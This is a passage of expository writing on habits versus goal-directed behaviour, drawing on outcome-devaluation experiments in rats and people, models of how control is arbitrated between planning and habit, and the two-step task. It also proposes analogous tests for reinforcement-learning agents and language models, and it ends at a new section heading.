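Bouton (2021) describes the usual design in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*. A rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then gives it pellets without the lever, followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it sick. Control rats receive the same pellets and injections at separate times, so they are ill just as often but don't come to dislike the pellets. Finally, all the rats get the lever back, but pressing it produces nothing during the test.

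Psychologists call this last stage an extinction test. If pellets still arrived, even a rat with only cached values would soon press less, as the Q-learner did in the maze. Without pellets, the rat can't learn from experience that pressing now has a bad result. If it presses less than the controls, it must be using what it already knew, namely that the lever produces pellets and that pellets are now disgusting. The controls are necessary because every rat eventually presses less when the pellets stop.

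The experimenter can also devalue a food by letting the animal eat its fill. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes a version in which each mouse serves as its own control. Before one test, the mouse had 45 minutes of access to the flavour of liquid food it had earned by pressing a lever, and before another, it had the same time with a different flavour. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had earned. Since they were about equally full both times, a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference.

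Adams and Dickinson first reported the effect in 1981, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, then paired the pellets with illness several times, after which the rats ate fewer of them. In the extinction test, these rats also pressed less than rats that had experienced the pellets and the illness separately. Thorndike's law of effect can't explain this, because under that law the reward isn't part of what the animal learns.

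### Belief and desire

Anthony Dickinson's definition of goal-directed action has two parts. As de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, put it, the agent must know that the action produces the outcome, and it must be able to evaluate the outcome by its present needs and use that evaluation in deciding whether to act. These are the belief criterion and the desire criterion. (Whether an animal that fails them wants nothing at all is a separate question.)

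To pass a devaluation test, a rat must know that pressing the lever delivers the pellet, and it must take the pellet's new value into account. If it keeps pressing, it may not know what the lever does, or it may know but fail to account for the new value.

Contingency degradation tests only the belief that pressing produces food. Suppose a rat has a 5 per cent chance of a pellet in any second when it presses, and otherwise gets nothing. The experimenter then adds free pellets, so that seconds without a press also have a 5 per cent chance. The pellets taste as good as before, and a press is just as likely to be followed by one, but pressing no longer improves the rat's chance of getting one. A rat that keeps track of what its presses cause should press less.

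A drop in pressing when free pellets are available is weaker evidence of planning than sensitivity to devaluation, because the animal experiences the free pellets as it acts. A Q-learner with one table entry for pressing and another for waiting would also press less. Free pellets would raise the entry for waiting until it matched the entry for pressing, and any effort involved in pressing would then lead the learner to choose waiting. The rat may also press less just because it spends more time eating.

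### Long training and reward schedules

In 1982 Adams reported that rats' sensitivity to devaluation depends on how long they have trained. According to *Habits as action sequences* (Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine, 2014), rats typically press less for a devalued food after around 250 rewarded presses, but after around 500 they press as much as the controls. Bouton notes that they would still reject the pellet if offered it. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* replots an experiment with 120 and 360 rewards, in which the effect of devaluation at the start of the test also depended on the amount of training.

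To show that practice creates habits, an experiment needs four groups: short and long training, each with and without devaluation. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* defines the classic effect as an interaction in which devaluation makes a large difference after short training and little or none after long training. If an experiment has only a long-trained group and the rats ignore devaluation, it can't show that practice was responsible.

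Dickinson and colleagues found that the reward schedule also affects how quickly habits develop. On a ratio schedule, each press has a fixed chance of producing a pellet. On an interval schedule, a pellet becomes available after a delay, and the next press collects it. Suppose a rat presses at random moments, ten times a minute on average. If one press in ten produces a pellet, the rat gets about one a minute, and pressing twice as fast doubles that. If a pellet becomes available an average of 30 seconds after the rat collects the last one, it gets one about every 36 seconds, and pressing twice as fast only shortens this to 33. Habits develop faster on interval schedules, where pressing faster has so little effect on how many pellets the rat gets.

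The number of repetitions alone is a poor guide to whether an action has become a habit. Bouton's group trained rats to press only while a 30-second tone was on, and after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses they still pressed less for a devalued pellet. Without a tone, around 360 rewarded presses had been enough to produce a habit. The rats trained with the tone had earned a pellet in only half of the tones. When every tone brought at least one pellet, a habit formed, even though the total number of rewarded presses was the same. Bouton suspects that animals stop attending to an action once its reward becomes predictable.

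Even long training with predictable rewards may not make an action habitual. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* points out that actions stayed sensitive to devaluation after extensive training in many studies, including a classic experiment in which rats performed two actions for two different foods.

### Learning that a food has lost its worth

In the maze example, the planner's model already included the cheese's new worth. Real rats may have to learn a food's new worth by tasting it again. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, review experiments in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for sucrose solution in a single session and then had one lithium injection to make them ill. Only rats that tasted the sucrose again before the test pressed less. The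 researchers call this effect of re-tasting incentive learning. On their account, the illness leaves a hidden link between the taste and being ill, and the rat discovers that sucrose is now unpleasant only when it next drinks some.

The psychologist Robert Rescorla trained hungry rats to earn pellets with one action and sucrose with another, then paired one of the foods with illness a single time. The rats cut back on the action that had earned that food, even though they had not tasted it since the illness.

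Balleine and colleagues thought the distance between the action and the food might explain the conflict. In their earlier experiments, rats had to press the lever and then push open a panel to reach the food, and illness reduced the pushing straight away but not the pressing. Rescorla's apparatus had no panel, so his levers and chains were the last step before the food.

To test this, they trained 16 thirsty rats to earn sucrose by pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, or by doing the two in the opposite order. Half of the rats received a lithium injection immediately after the sucrose session, and half received it six hours later, too late for them to associate the illness with the sucrose. In the extinction test the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but they performed the first action just as often. In a second experiment,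 every rat was injected immediately, and half of them then tasted sucrose again. Tasting it again reduced how often they performed the first action but did not affect the second.

The researchers conclude that a Pavlovian influence on the action closest to the food changes as soon as the food is paired with illness, while the earlier action depends on what the food was like when the rat last consumed it. Eight rats per group is a small sample, but the result affects how to interpret a devaluation test. A rat that keeps pressing may be a planner that hasn't yet learned the food's new worth, and one that stops may have been put off by a Pavlovian reaction, without working out what the action would bring.

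A careful experimenter therefore lets the animal encounter the devalued food before the test, a step that *Investigating habits* describes as part of Adams's procedure. The animal also has to remember what it learned. *The effect of lesions of the insular cortex on instrumental conditioning* (2000) reports that damage to a taste area of the rat's cortex weakened the effect of devaluation by satiety, but only in an extinction test. The rats with this damage seem to have had trouble recalling the food's changed value without the food there to remind them.

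### Five failures to create habits in people

Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that long training creates habits in people too. Their 31 participants spent one or three days pressing keys for snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. The three-day group kept pressing for that snack anyway. De Wit and colleagues knew of no other experiment that had shown this in people, and they tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to produce the effect.

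| Experiment | People | What they worked for | Training compared | How the outcome lost its worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 74 | Avoiding a shock to either wrist | 2 or 33 trials per signal | Experimenter disconnected one electrode |
| 1B | 72 | Avoiding a loud noise in either ear | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Experimenter removed one earpiece |
| 2 | 43 | Coins with symbols on them | 32 or 160 trials per signal | Announcement of a "stock market crash" |
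| 3A | 64 | M&Ms and corn chips | 1 or 3 days | Eating one snack until it no longer appealed |
| 3B | 51 | M&Ms and popcorn | 1 or 3 days | Eating one snack until it no longer appealed |

People adjusted well in all the experiments with detailed results. In Experiment 1A, they cut their responses to the signal for the disconnected shock by 74 per cent and their responses to the other signal by 2 per cent. Longer training did not reliably reduce this difference in any of the five experiments. The result closest to a habit came from Experiment 1B, where the middle group adapted somewhat less well than the briefly trained group, but the group with twice as much training as the middle group did not. In Experiment 3A, which closely copied Tricomi's procedure, the three-day group had pressed about 8,600 times on average and the one-day group about 1,900. Both groups pressed less for the snack they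 were tired of, and a model in which training length made no difference fitted the data about four times as well as one in which it did.

Small samples are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the researchers planned for groups large enough to detect an effect half the size of Tricomi's. The first three experiments are easier to discount than the two replications of Tricomi's study. A person who has just watched an experimenter unplug an electrode needs little foresight to stop avoiding its shocks, and 33 trials is little practice by everyday standards.

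People with obsessive-compulsive disorder do worse on some of these tasks. If practice doesn't increase errors on a task, the patients' errors may not be a sign of strong habits. De Wit and colleagues think the patients more likely have difficulty with goal-directed control.

### Habits that turn back into goal-directed actions

Bouton offers another explanation for the human failures: the training created a habit, but some other feature of the experiment undid it. His group has found that habits are easily undone in rats. In one experiment, rats trained long enough to form a habit had a single session in which pressing earned sucrose instead of their usual grain pellets, or the reverse. Devaluing the original pellet then reduced their pressing, but had no effect on rats without the surprise session. In another experiment, the researchers devalued the pellet first and then, just before the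 test, gave the rats half an hour with an unrelated food in their home cages, which also reduced their pressing.

A change of surroundings has the same effect. The researchers gave rats a little training in one box and much more in a second, which looked, smelled and felt different. After devaluation in both boxes, the rats kept pressing in the second box but pressed less in the first. Their pressing was also goal-directed in a third box, where they had never pressed before.

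The rats must have kept their knowledge of what the lever produced, since none of these changes taught it to them again. So when an animal ignores devaluation, the test shows how it is choosing in that place at that moment, not what it is capable of. The recovery is evidence against any theory in which habits overwrite earlier knowledge. Reinforcement-learning accounts that keep both cached values and a model can accommodate it, though Bouton doubts that existing ones explain why context should determine which of the two the animal uses.

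### Planners that look habitual

An agent could fail a devaluation test while planning every choice. Suppose the rat in the two-room maze falls ill after eating cheese in its home cage. It might conclude that cheese is now bad everywhere, or only in the cage. In the second case, planning at the junction still gives a value of 4 for turning left, so the rat turns left. Simulated planners that sort their experience into separate contexts keep working for a devalued food after long training. They also refuse the food when it is offered separately, so the usual check on whether devaluation worked would not detect that they still value the food in the training context.

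Experimenters can make this less likely by devaluing the food in the place where they will test the animal. Bouton's group did so in its experiments on context, and well-trained rats still pressed for pellets that had made them sick in the same box. This counts against an explanation based on place alone. But a rat might also distinguish sessions in which it works for pellets from those in which it gets them without working, and that difference seems hard to remove without letting the rat press for the devalued food.

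Dezfouli and colleagues propose a different kind of planner, which chooses between whole sequences of actions. A rat in a lever experiment presses, goes to the food tray, eats and presses again. With enough practice, "go to the tray, then press" may become a single unit with its own stored value. The food now arrives in the middle of the unit, where the planner no longer evaluates it, so devaluing the food doesn't change the choice.

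They found signs of such units in 15 people who played 270 rounds of a two-stage game. The first choice usually led to one of two slot machines but sometimes led to the other, and the player then chose one of the machine's two arms. After a win, players who repeated their first choice also tended to repeat their choice of arm, even when they reached the other machine. A learner with cached values would have chosen the best arm for the machine it reached. These players seem to have chosen both actions at the start and carried them out whichever machine they reached.

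Dezfouli and colleagues also gave 20 rats about 450 rewards each, gave half of them an aversion to sucrose, and then tested them all for ten minutes without sucrose. In the first five minutes the two groups pressed equally often (p = 0.91), so the rats looked habitual. In the last five minutes, the rats with the aversion pressed less (p = 0.016). Cached values alone don't predict this difference, because neither group was getting sucrose and their values should have fallen together. The researchers suggest that the rats' action sequences broke down once they stopped producing rewards, though they accept that the absence of sucrose may have acted as a change of context. Under either explanation, whether these rats are classed as habitual depends on which half of the test is counted.

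### The same test for machines

Researchers can run a better-controlled version of the experiment on a machine, because they can switch off its learning and copy its memory.

1. Train the agent in an environment where one action leads to a red token and another to a blue one, with red worth slightly more. Save copies after short and long training.
2. Give the agent red tokens away from both actions, now with a reward of 0, and let it learn from them. Give a control copy the same tokens with their old reward.
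3. Make two copies of the result. Switch off all learning in one, and let the other make a fixed number of offline updates, such as replay, without any new contact with the environment.
4. Put each copy back at the start, record its first action, and stop before any token or reward appears.
5. Offer each copy the two tokens directly. If it still takes red, the devaluation failed and its first action is no evidence either way.

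A researcher can restore a saved agent and record its first choice thousands of times, but can record a rat's first choice only once because the rat learns from every unrewarded press that follows.

The predictions below are for the devalued copies. A goal-conditioned agent takes a description of its current goal as an extra input.

| Agent | First action with learning off | First action after offline updates |
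|---|---|---|
| Cached-value learner without replay | Goes for red | Goes for red, because it has no offline updates to make |
| Dyna | Goes for red | Goes for blue, if its model records which token follows each action and uses the token's new worth |
| Search agent | Goes for blue, if its search reaches the tokens and scores them by their present worth | The same |
| Goal-conditioned agent | Goes for blue if someone changes its goal to blue; otherwise goes for red | The same, unless the updates also change its goal |

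An agent that searches may still fail the test, since a model like MuZero's need not represent which token an action brings. A goal-conditioned agent, by contrast, can pass without looking ahead. If it has learned by trial and error to go left when its goal is "red" and right when its goal is "blue", changing the goal changes its action immediately. It would satisfy something like the desire criterion, with an engineer supplying the desire, but passing wouldn't show that it knows what its actions lead to.

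A neural network stores all its values in the same weights, so learning that red tokens are worthless may lower the value of the action that leads to them just because the network represents the two similarly. The researcher should run a model-free network of the same size through all five steps. If it also switches to blue, the original network's switch is not evidence of planning.

Researchers have run devaluation on simulated agents, in models built to explain animal behaviour. In *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, an agent earned a reward of 1 by pressing a lever and then entering a food tray. The food's reward then changed to −1, and the simulation measured what the agent did next. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* presents another model that reproduces the resistance of habits to devaluation. These simulations are meant to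 reproduce the behaviour of rats, so a model would fail if its agent stayed flexible however long it trained, even though an engineer testing whether an agent would drop an outdated aim would hope for that result.

### Language models on related tasks

*Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested three language models on a task that resembles devaluation. In each run, a model chose between two planets 250 times, winning or losing 100 gold coins each time. At first one planet won 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. Later these odds changed without warning, sometimes reversing and sometimes becoming equal. The prompt for each choice listed all earlier choices and results. Each model did 200 runs with the changes in a fixed order and 200 with them in a random order. The table gives the random-order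 results, with human data for reference.

| | Switched planet after a loss | Choices of the old best planet before first leaving it | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 27.4 | 118 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 21% | 10.1 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 10.9 | 131 |
| People | 50% | 2.9 | 137 |

All three models nearly always stayed with a planet after a win but were slow to leave one after a loss. Some delay is sensible, since even the better planet loses one time in five, but staying with the old planet for 10 or 27 turns after the odds have changed is harder to justify. Total winnings don't reveal this problem. Gemini-3-Flash won almost as often as people did, and DeepSeek-V3.2 won more under the random order than under the fixed one (118 against 84) even though it took longer to leave the old planet.

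The experiment doesn't test whether this is a habit in Dickinson's sense, because the coins are worth the same throughout and only the planet that provides them changes. The model also receives the result of every choice, so a Q-learner with a high learning rate could do well by trial and error, although it would fail a devaluation test. A model could also adjust slowly to new odds but respond at once when told that the coins were worthless.

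Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, use "goal-directedness" for something else again, the extent to which a model uses its abilities towards a goal it has been given. They compare its performance with what it could achieve by using those abilities fully:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

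In one task, a model measures blocks with an imprecise ruler and builds the tallest tower it can from two of them. Suppose random choices would produce towers averaging 15 centimetres, and full use of the model's measuring skill would produce towers averaging 18. If its towers average 17, it scores (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67. The researchers tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025 and found that most scored below 1. Models often took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task, and encouragement in the prompt helped only somewhat.

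An agent with a rigid routine for building tall towers could score 1 here and still keep building them after its user asked for short ones. Stopping measurement too soon could give a bad score even to an agent that considered the consequences of every action. Everitt and colleagues recognise a related problem with another of their measures, the number of times a model repeats a measurement. Language models can get stuck repeating the same output, so a high count may not reflect persistence.

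A devaluation test for a language model would need two kinds of reward. In the planet game, one planet could pay in gold and the other in silver, for 20 rounds in some runs and 200 in others. The researcher would then announce in a separate message that gold had become worthless, and the model would choose a planet without seeing what it earned. If it kept choosing the gold planet after 200 rounds but not after 20, the effect of devaluation would depend on the amount of training, as Adams found in rats. Because the loss of value is announced, the test would most resemble the "stock market crash" in de Wit's second experiment, which people handled well. It would detect only habits that form within a single prompt, since the model's weights stay fixed while it plays. To look for habits in the weights, a researcher would have to reward the choice of planet during training, lower the value of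 gold in separate training examples that never mention the planets, and then ask the model to choose.

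## How control is divided between habit and planning

Bouton's well-trained rats pressed a lever by habit in one box and in a goal-directed way in another, so some process had to determine which kind of control governed each press. This process is called arbitration, and it may require only a comparison of two numbers.

Studies of brain damage in rats give some reason to think that habit and planning are separable. Rats that lose the dopamine supply to the dorsolateral striatum, a region associated with habit, still work less for a devalued food even after long training. After damage to the prelimbic cortex, at the front of the brain, even briefly trained rats go on working for a food they no longer want. Daw and colleagues conclude that each system can stand in for the other. *Hierarchical Action Control* cautions that the second result may not show that a habit has taken over, because the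 rats may be failing to recall what they learned or failing to act on it.

### Trusting the more certain system

In 2005 Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain takes the value of each action from whichever system is less uncertain about it. In their model, each system keeps a range of possible values for an action, with a probability for each. The variance of that range, written Var below, measures the system's uncertainty:

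Q(s, a) = Q_plan(s, a) if Var_plan(s, a) < Var_cache(s, a), and Q_cache(s, a) otherwise

The agent then usually chooses an action with a high value. Uncertainty here means ignorance of an action's value, not randomness in its outcome. A rat that knows exactly half its presses bring food is certain of the value of pressing, even though it can't predict the result of any one press.

Early in training, the planner's estimates are more certain than the habit system's. Practice makes both more certain, but only up to a point, because both systems give old experience less weight in case the world has changed. The planner is then at a disadvantage because errors build up during its search. Pressing the lever is two steps away from eating, and after enough training the cached value of pressing becomes more certain than the planner's estimate. From then on, the rat presses by habit. This result depends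 on the search errors, which the researchers assumed.

Entering the food tray is only one step from eating, so the planner has less search to do and keeps control of that action. Real rats may show the same difference. In one experiment, long-trained rats still went to the tray less often after devaluation, though the effect was statistically significant only when three groups were pooled. The theory also explains why rats that work for two foods with two different actions tend to stay goal-directed. They have less experience with each action, and the planner works better than the habit system when data are limited.

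By the same reasoning, unexpected changes should favour the planner. This fits Bouton's finding that a single session with a different food made a habit goal-directed again. Daw and colleagues also suggest that the thirsty rats had to taste the devalued sucrose again before they pressed less for it because the taste made the planner's estimates more certain, which let the planner override the habit. They therefore predict that rats with a disabled habit system would press less without tasting the sucrose again, whereas on the usual account they would still need to taste it.

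### Is it worth stopping to think?

Mehdi Keramati, Amir Dezfouli and Payam Piray started from the time that planning takes. In *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, an agent works out the value of an action by planning only if

VPI(a) > R̄ × τ

VPI, the value of perfect information, is the reward the agent can expect to gain from learning exactly what action *a* is worth. R̄ is the average reward the agent has been collecting per second, and τ is the number of seconds it needs to plan. So the right-hand side is the reward it would give up by pausing to plan.

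Information is worth having only if it might change the choice. Suppose the rat at the junction knows that turning right is worth 3, but its experience leaves it unsure whether turning left is worth 2, 4 or 6, each equally likely. Left is worth 4 on average, so the rat would go left by habit. If left is worth 2, finding this out would gain the rat 1, because it would turn right instead. If left is worth 4 or 6, the rat would go left anyway and gain nothing. The value of perfect information is therefore 1/3 × 1, or about 0.33. If the rat has been getting 0.1 of reward a second and planning takes two seconds, it gives up 0.2 by planning, so it should plan. At 0.2 a second it would give up 0.4, so it should turn left without planning.

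With practice, the range narrows. Once the rat is sure that turning left is worth between 3.5 and 4.5, no value in that range would make it turn right, so planning can't improve its choice. In the simulations, an agent that had earned 40 rewards before devaluation was still planning, while one that had earned 240 had stopped planning after almost 100.

The agent can also eventually switch from habit back to planning during the test. When pellets stop arriving, the average reward falls, so the agent loses less reward by pausing to plan. The cached values of the available actions also move closer together, which makes information about them more valuable. Once the agent is planning again, it presses less. A similar process may explain why Dezfouli's rats ignored devaluation for five minutes and then responded to it.

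Reaction times support the idea that planning gives way to a faster process. Rats at a fork look back and forth less as they learn a maze. In one experiment, people responded more slowly while they were working out which response was rewarded than once they knew, and they slowed down again after the experimenters reversed the rule. Their movements took the same time throughout, so general hesitancy is an unlikely explanation.

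The two theories lead to different predictions about a rat that works for two foods. Keramati and colleagues predict that the rat will keep planning if the foods are equally attractive, because the ranges of their values will always overlap, but will form a habit if it clearly prefers one. The rule from 2005 applies to each action separately, so how the foods compare makes no difference.

Keramati and colleagues assume that planning always gives the right answer. They accept that this is false in some situations, such as just after a rule changes, when the model is out of date.

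### Planning as effort

A person can usually spare a few seconds, but planning is also tiring and gets in the way of other thinking. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018), in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, suggest that people keep track of how much reward each way of choosing has brought them in a given task, and subtract a cost from the total for planning. They plan if

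average reward from planning − average reward from habit > cost of planning

Other experiments support the idea that people weigh the effort of mental control against its rewards. When people can choose between tasks, they tend to avoid the one that needs more control, but higher pay makes them more willing to do it.

This rule can also produce a shift to habit. As cached values improve with practice, planning adds less reward but may take about as much time and effort as before. Control can therefore shift once habits are good enough, even if they are no more certain than plans.

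The rules overlap more than they first appear to. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, a 2026 review, describes a single calculation of benefits and drawbacks that includes both uncertainty and mental resources. When a habit is uncertain, planning might earn more reward, but it also takes time. Researchers still disagree about which quantities the brain tracks. To find out, they need a task in which habit and planning lead to different choices.

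### A trip to the wrong planet

Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced the most widely used task of this kind, the two-step task, in 2011. In a version with a space story, the player chooses between two spaceships. Ship A flies to the red planet on 70 per cent of trips and to the purple planet on the rest, and ship B does the reverse. On each planet, the player picks one of two aliens, which may give them treasure. The chance that each alien gives treasure drifts slowly between 25 and 75 per cent, so the player has to keep learning.

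The informative trips are the ones that go to the unusual planet. Suppose the player values both ships and both planets at 0.5, takes ship A, lands on purple and gets treasure, which counts as 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of purple rises to 0.75. A model-free learner also credits the ship it took, so A rises to 0.75 while B stays at 0.5, and it takes A again. (This version passes the reward straight back to the first choice.) A planner works out where each ship is likely to go:

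- Ship A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575
- Ship B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

The model-based learner switches to B, the ship that usually goes to purple, although a different ship reached the treasure. After a common transition, the two learners behave alike.

| Last trip | Model-free learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual planet, treasure | Same ship | Same ship |
| Unusual planet, treasure | Same ship | Other ship |
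| Usual planet, no treasure | Other ship | Other ship |
| Unusual planet, no treasure | Other ship | Same ship |

People fall in between. A reward makes them more likely to repeat their choice of ship, as it would a model-free learner, but less so if the ship went to the unusual planet. Researchers usually describe this with a weight, *w*, between 0 and 1:

Q = w × Q_plan + (1 − w) × Q_cache

At a weight of 0.5, the player above would value A at about 0.66 and B at about 0.59, and would lean towards A. Both systems influence this choice, whereas the 2005 rule gives control to only one. Daw and colleagues did mention in 2005 that a weighted average was also possible.

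Planning appears to draw on limited mental resources. Kool and colleagues describe an experiment in which people showed almost no sign of planning on trials where they also had to hold numbers in memory. Disrupting part of the right prefrontal cortex with magnetic stimulation also made people's choices more model-free. Children hardly plan at all in this task.

But the task is a poor test of whether people plan when planning earns them more, because planning earns little extra in this task. Suppose the chance of treasure is 60 per cent on one planet and 50 per cent on the other. The right ship brings treasure on 57 per cent of trips and the wrong one on 53 per cent, so always choosing the right ship gains only four more treasures per hundred trips than always choosing the wrong one. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) identifies five features of the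 task that make planning less effective. In the paper's simulations, agents that planned more did not reliably earn more, and neither did human participants who planned more.

That is hard to reconcile with a strict cost-benefit theory, which predicts that people would have given up planning in the original task. Perhaps they had too little time to discover that planning was useless, or assumed that it would help because it usually does. The theory fits behavior better in tasks where planning helps. *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* reports two experiments in which people planned more when planning was the more accurate strategy. According to *Need for cognition does not account for individual differences in metacontrol*, people also plan more when the stakes are higher, and less when they have to keep relearning which choices lead where.

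Uncertainty also seems to matter, depending on how complex the task is. *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration* reports that people tended to plan more as the task became more complex, but fell back on model-free learning when it was both complex and uncertain. Comparing variances doesn't obviously predict this, but a planner that weighs effort against its chance of success might well stop planning at that point.

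### Planners and the devaluation test

If model-free learning in the two-step task is the source of habits, people who show more of it should do worse on a devaluation test. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, gave 90 people both tests. Participants played two interleaved versions of the two-step task, one for gold coins and one for silver. Each coin was worth 25 cents and each choice cost 1 cent. After 200 trials, participants learned that their container for one kind of coin was full, so any more of those coins would be worthless. They then had 20 more trials, ten in each game, without seeing what they won. Someone who took the change in value into account would stop playing for the worthless coins and save the cent.

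People who had planned more while learning were better at stopping. The amount of model-free learning they had shown made no detectable difference. Many participants either stopped completely or carried on as before, and those who carried on had shown no sign of planning while learning. The pattern was the same in a second experiment, in which 95 people chose between an option that usually led to gold and one that usually led to silver.

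So both tests seem to measure planning. A person who fails the devaluation test may have an ordinary capacity for learning from reward but little capacity for planning. The result is a correlation, and people who pay attention might do well at both tests, though Gillan and colleagues found that differences in understanding the instructions did not account for the correlation. The study also does not show whether practice produces habits, since everyone in each experiment had the same amount of training.

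A devaluation test alone can't distinguish a strong habit from weak planning. Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026) try to measure both at once in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*. Their 60 participants learned habitual action sequences while also having to take goal-directed actions, which sometimes matched the habit and sometimes conflicted with it.

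### Do mixed choices come from two systems?

A purely model-free learner can pass for a planner in the two-step task if it remembers enough. Suppose it treats "treasure on purple last time" as part of its present situation. By trial and error it can learn that ship B pays well in that situation and ship A pays well after treasure on red. It will then switch ships after a rewarded trip to the unusual planet, as a planner would, without ever working out where a ship goes. (Recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one trial to the next, can acquire strategies like this.)

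In 2020 Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare argued that planning can also be mistaken for a mixture of planning and habit when people misunderstand the task. Someone who thinks one spaceship is luckier than the other has a sensible reason to take it again after finding treasure, wherever it went. When the researchers explained the task more fully, people's choices became mostly model-based.

*Model-based planning in structured foraging environments* (Zalabak, Bustamante and Kool, 2026) suggests that better instructions don't always remove the mixture of habit and planning. Participants collected coins on three islands for 30 minutes. Each harvest from an island's treasure chest yielded about 12 per cent less than the one before, so it eventually made sense to leave. They then chose between two boats, each of which went to its usual island 80 per cent of the time and to the other boat's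 usual island otherwise. Before starting, participants had to choose the correct boat ten times in a row.

The 127 people in the analysis still had an average planning weight of 0.52. After a common transition, they were more likely to aim for an island again if the payoff there had been good. After a rare transition, a good payoff made no difference, as one would expect if planning and model-free learning had opposite effects that cancelled out. Passing the test showed that people knew the routes, but it could not rule out that they believed some boats were lucky.

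The study also connects planning with the decision to leave. Under the marginal value theorem, a simple rule from foraging theory, an animal should leave when its next harvest would bring in less per second than its average so far. It can follow this rule without a model of what lies elsewhere. But participants left sooner when the other islands had been rich, and the effect was stronger in those who planned more when choosing boats.

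Collins and Cockburn (2020), in *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, doubt that two systems are enough to describe how behavior is controlled. To plan, an agent has to know its goal, remember where each action leads, search through the possibilities and act on the result. A fault in any of these operations can make a planner look model-free. If a memory task reduces *w*, it might be disrupting any of the operations planning requires. Other operations, such as judging how good an outcome is, may serve both kinds of learning. Collins and Cockburn also suspect that much of the fast learning in laboratory tasks comes from working memory, which a two-way analysis would have to assign to one system or the other.

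Researchers have repeatedly linked planning to goal-directed action but have had much less success linking model-free learning to habit. Gillan's results are an example. One possible reason is that habits don't involve stored values at all.

This criticism does not contradict the lesion results, because different parts of the brain could contribute to different operations without each running a complete algorithm. But it does make *w* hard to interpret, since many combinations of processes could have produced the pattern of choices that a weight of 0.5 summarises.

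### Machines that decide how long to plan

MuZero combines habit and planning at every move by using its learned policy and values to guide its search, but it runs the same number of simulations whether the move is obvious or difficult. Daw and colleagues had suggested a more flexible scheme, in which a planner compares uncertainties at each step to decide whether to search further or use a cached value.

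An agent can also learn how much to search. In 2017 Jessica Hamrick and colleagues built a controller that chose how many times to simulate a spacecraft's flight before firing its engines, and which of several models to use. Each simulation carried a penalty. The controller, itself model-free, learned from experience how much simulation was worth the penalty and ran more simulations on harder problems.

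The network in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* similarly chooses, at each point in a maze, whether to take a step or spend time imagining a route. It learns to imagine routes when doing so helps, and the length of its pauses varies much as people's thinking times do.

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Users can sometimes limit the length of this reasoning, but within that limit the model determines when to stop. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, which it described in January 2025, by rewarding correct answers in the required format. The model's reasoning grew longer during training, although DeepSeek didn't reward length. Continuing to reason is then a learned response, even if some of the reasoning is planning. Longer reasoning isn't always planning, since a model may be checking its arithmetic or recalling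 a fact.

### Is choosing when to deliberate a kind of foresight?

Deciding to stop and think looks like foresight, because the agent seems to anticipate that its first impulse might be wrong. The value of perfect information even takes the form of a forecast, since it estimates how much better the agent will do if it plans.

But in the model by Keramati and colleagues, that forecast comes entirely from the habit system's stored ranges. Suppose the cheese is devalued away from the maze. The well-trained rat's range for turning left is still 3.5 to 4.5, so the arbitrator doesn't trigger planning. The rat turns left and fails the devaluation test, although planning with its model would have led it to turn right. The other rules have the same weakness, because devaluing the cheese doesn't make a cached value more uncertain or change how much reward planning has brought in the past.

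If the arbitrator also planned, by imagining what would happen if it let the habit go ahead, it would need a way to decide whether that planning was worth the time. At some point the agent has to start planning without first thinking about whether to. Kool and colleagues give the example of someone who has learned to check the traffic reports before leaving work. The check is a habit, and it leads the person to plan a route home.

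So a creature can be good at choosing when to deliberate without any foresight about its own thinking. Some people seem to have that foresight. For example, someone who has heard that a road is closed may realize at breakfast that they are likely to take it home out of habit, and remind themselves to think about the route before driving back.

Reaction times could help show whether an animal does anything similar. For a well-trained agent, the model by Keramati and colleagues predicts that planning time will rise only partway through the test, after rewards have stopped coming. A rat that already paused at the junction on its first trip after the cheese lost its value would need a better arbitrator, one that could use information about an outcome to trigger a check on a habit.

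## Planning that appears without a built-in model

A rat that pauses at a junction presumably already has a model and only has to decide whether to use it. Some artificial agents, by contrast, seem to plan even though nobody gave them a model or a search procedure. The terms "model-free" and "model-based" can describe how such an agent learned, what parts its designers gave it, or what it computes when it acts, and an agent can be model-free in one of these senses and model-based in another.

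| Agent | How it learned | Built-in model? | What it computes when it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner | From real rewards | No | Compares stored values |
| Dyna-Q | From real and imagined rewards | Yes | Compares stored values |
| MuZero | From stored games and its own searches | Yes | Searches with its model |
| A recurrent network that plays Sokoban | From real rewards | No | Unknown until someone looks inside |

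### A puzzle solver trained by reward alone

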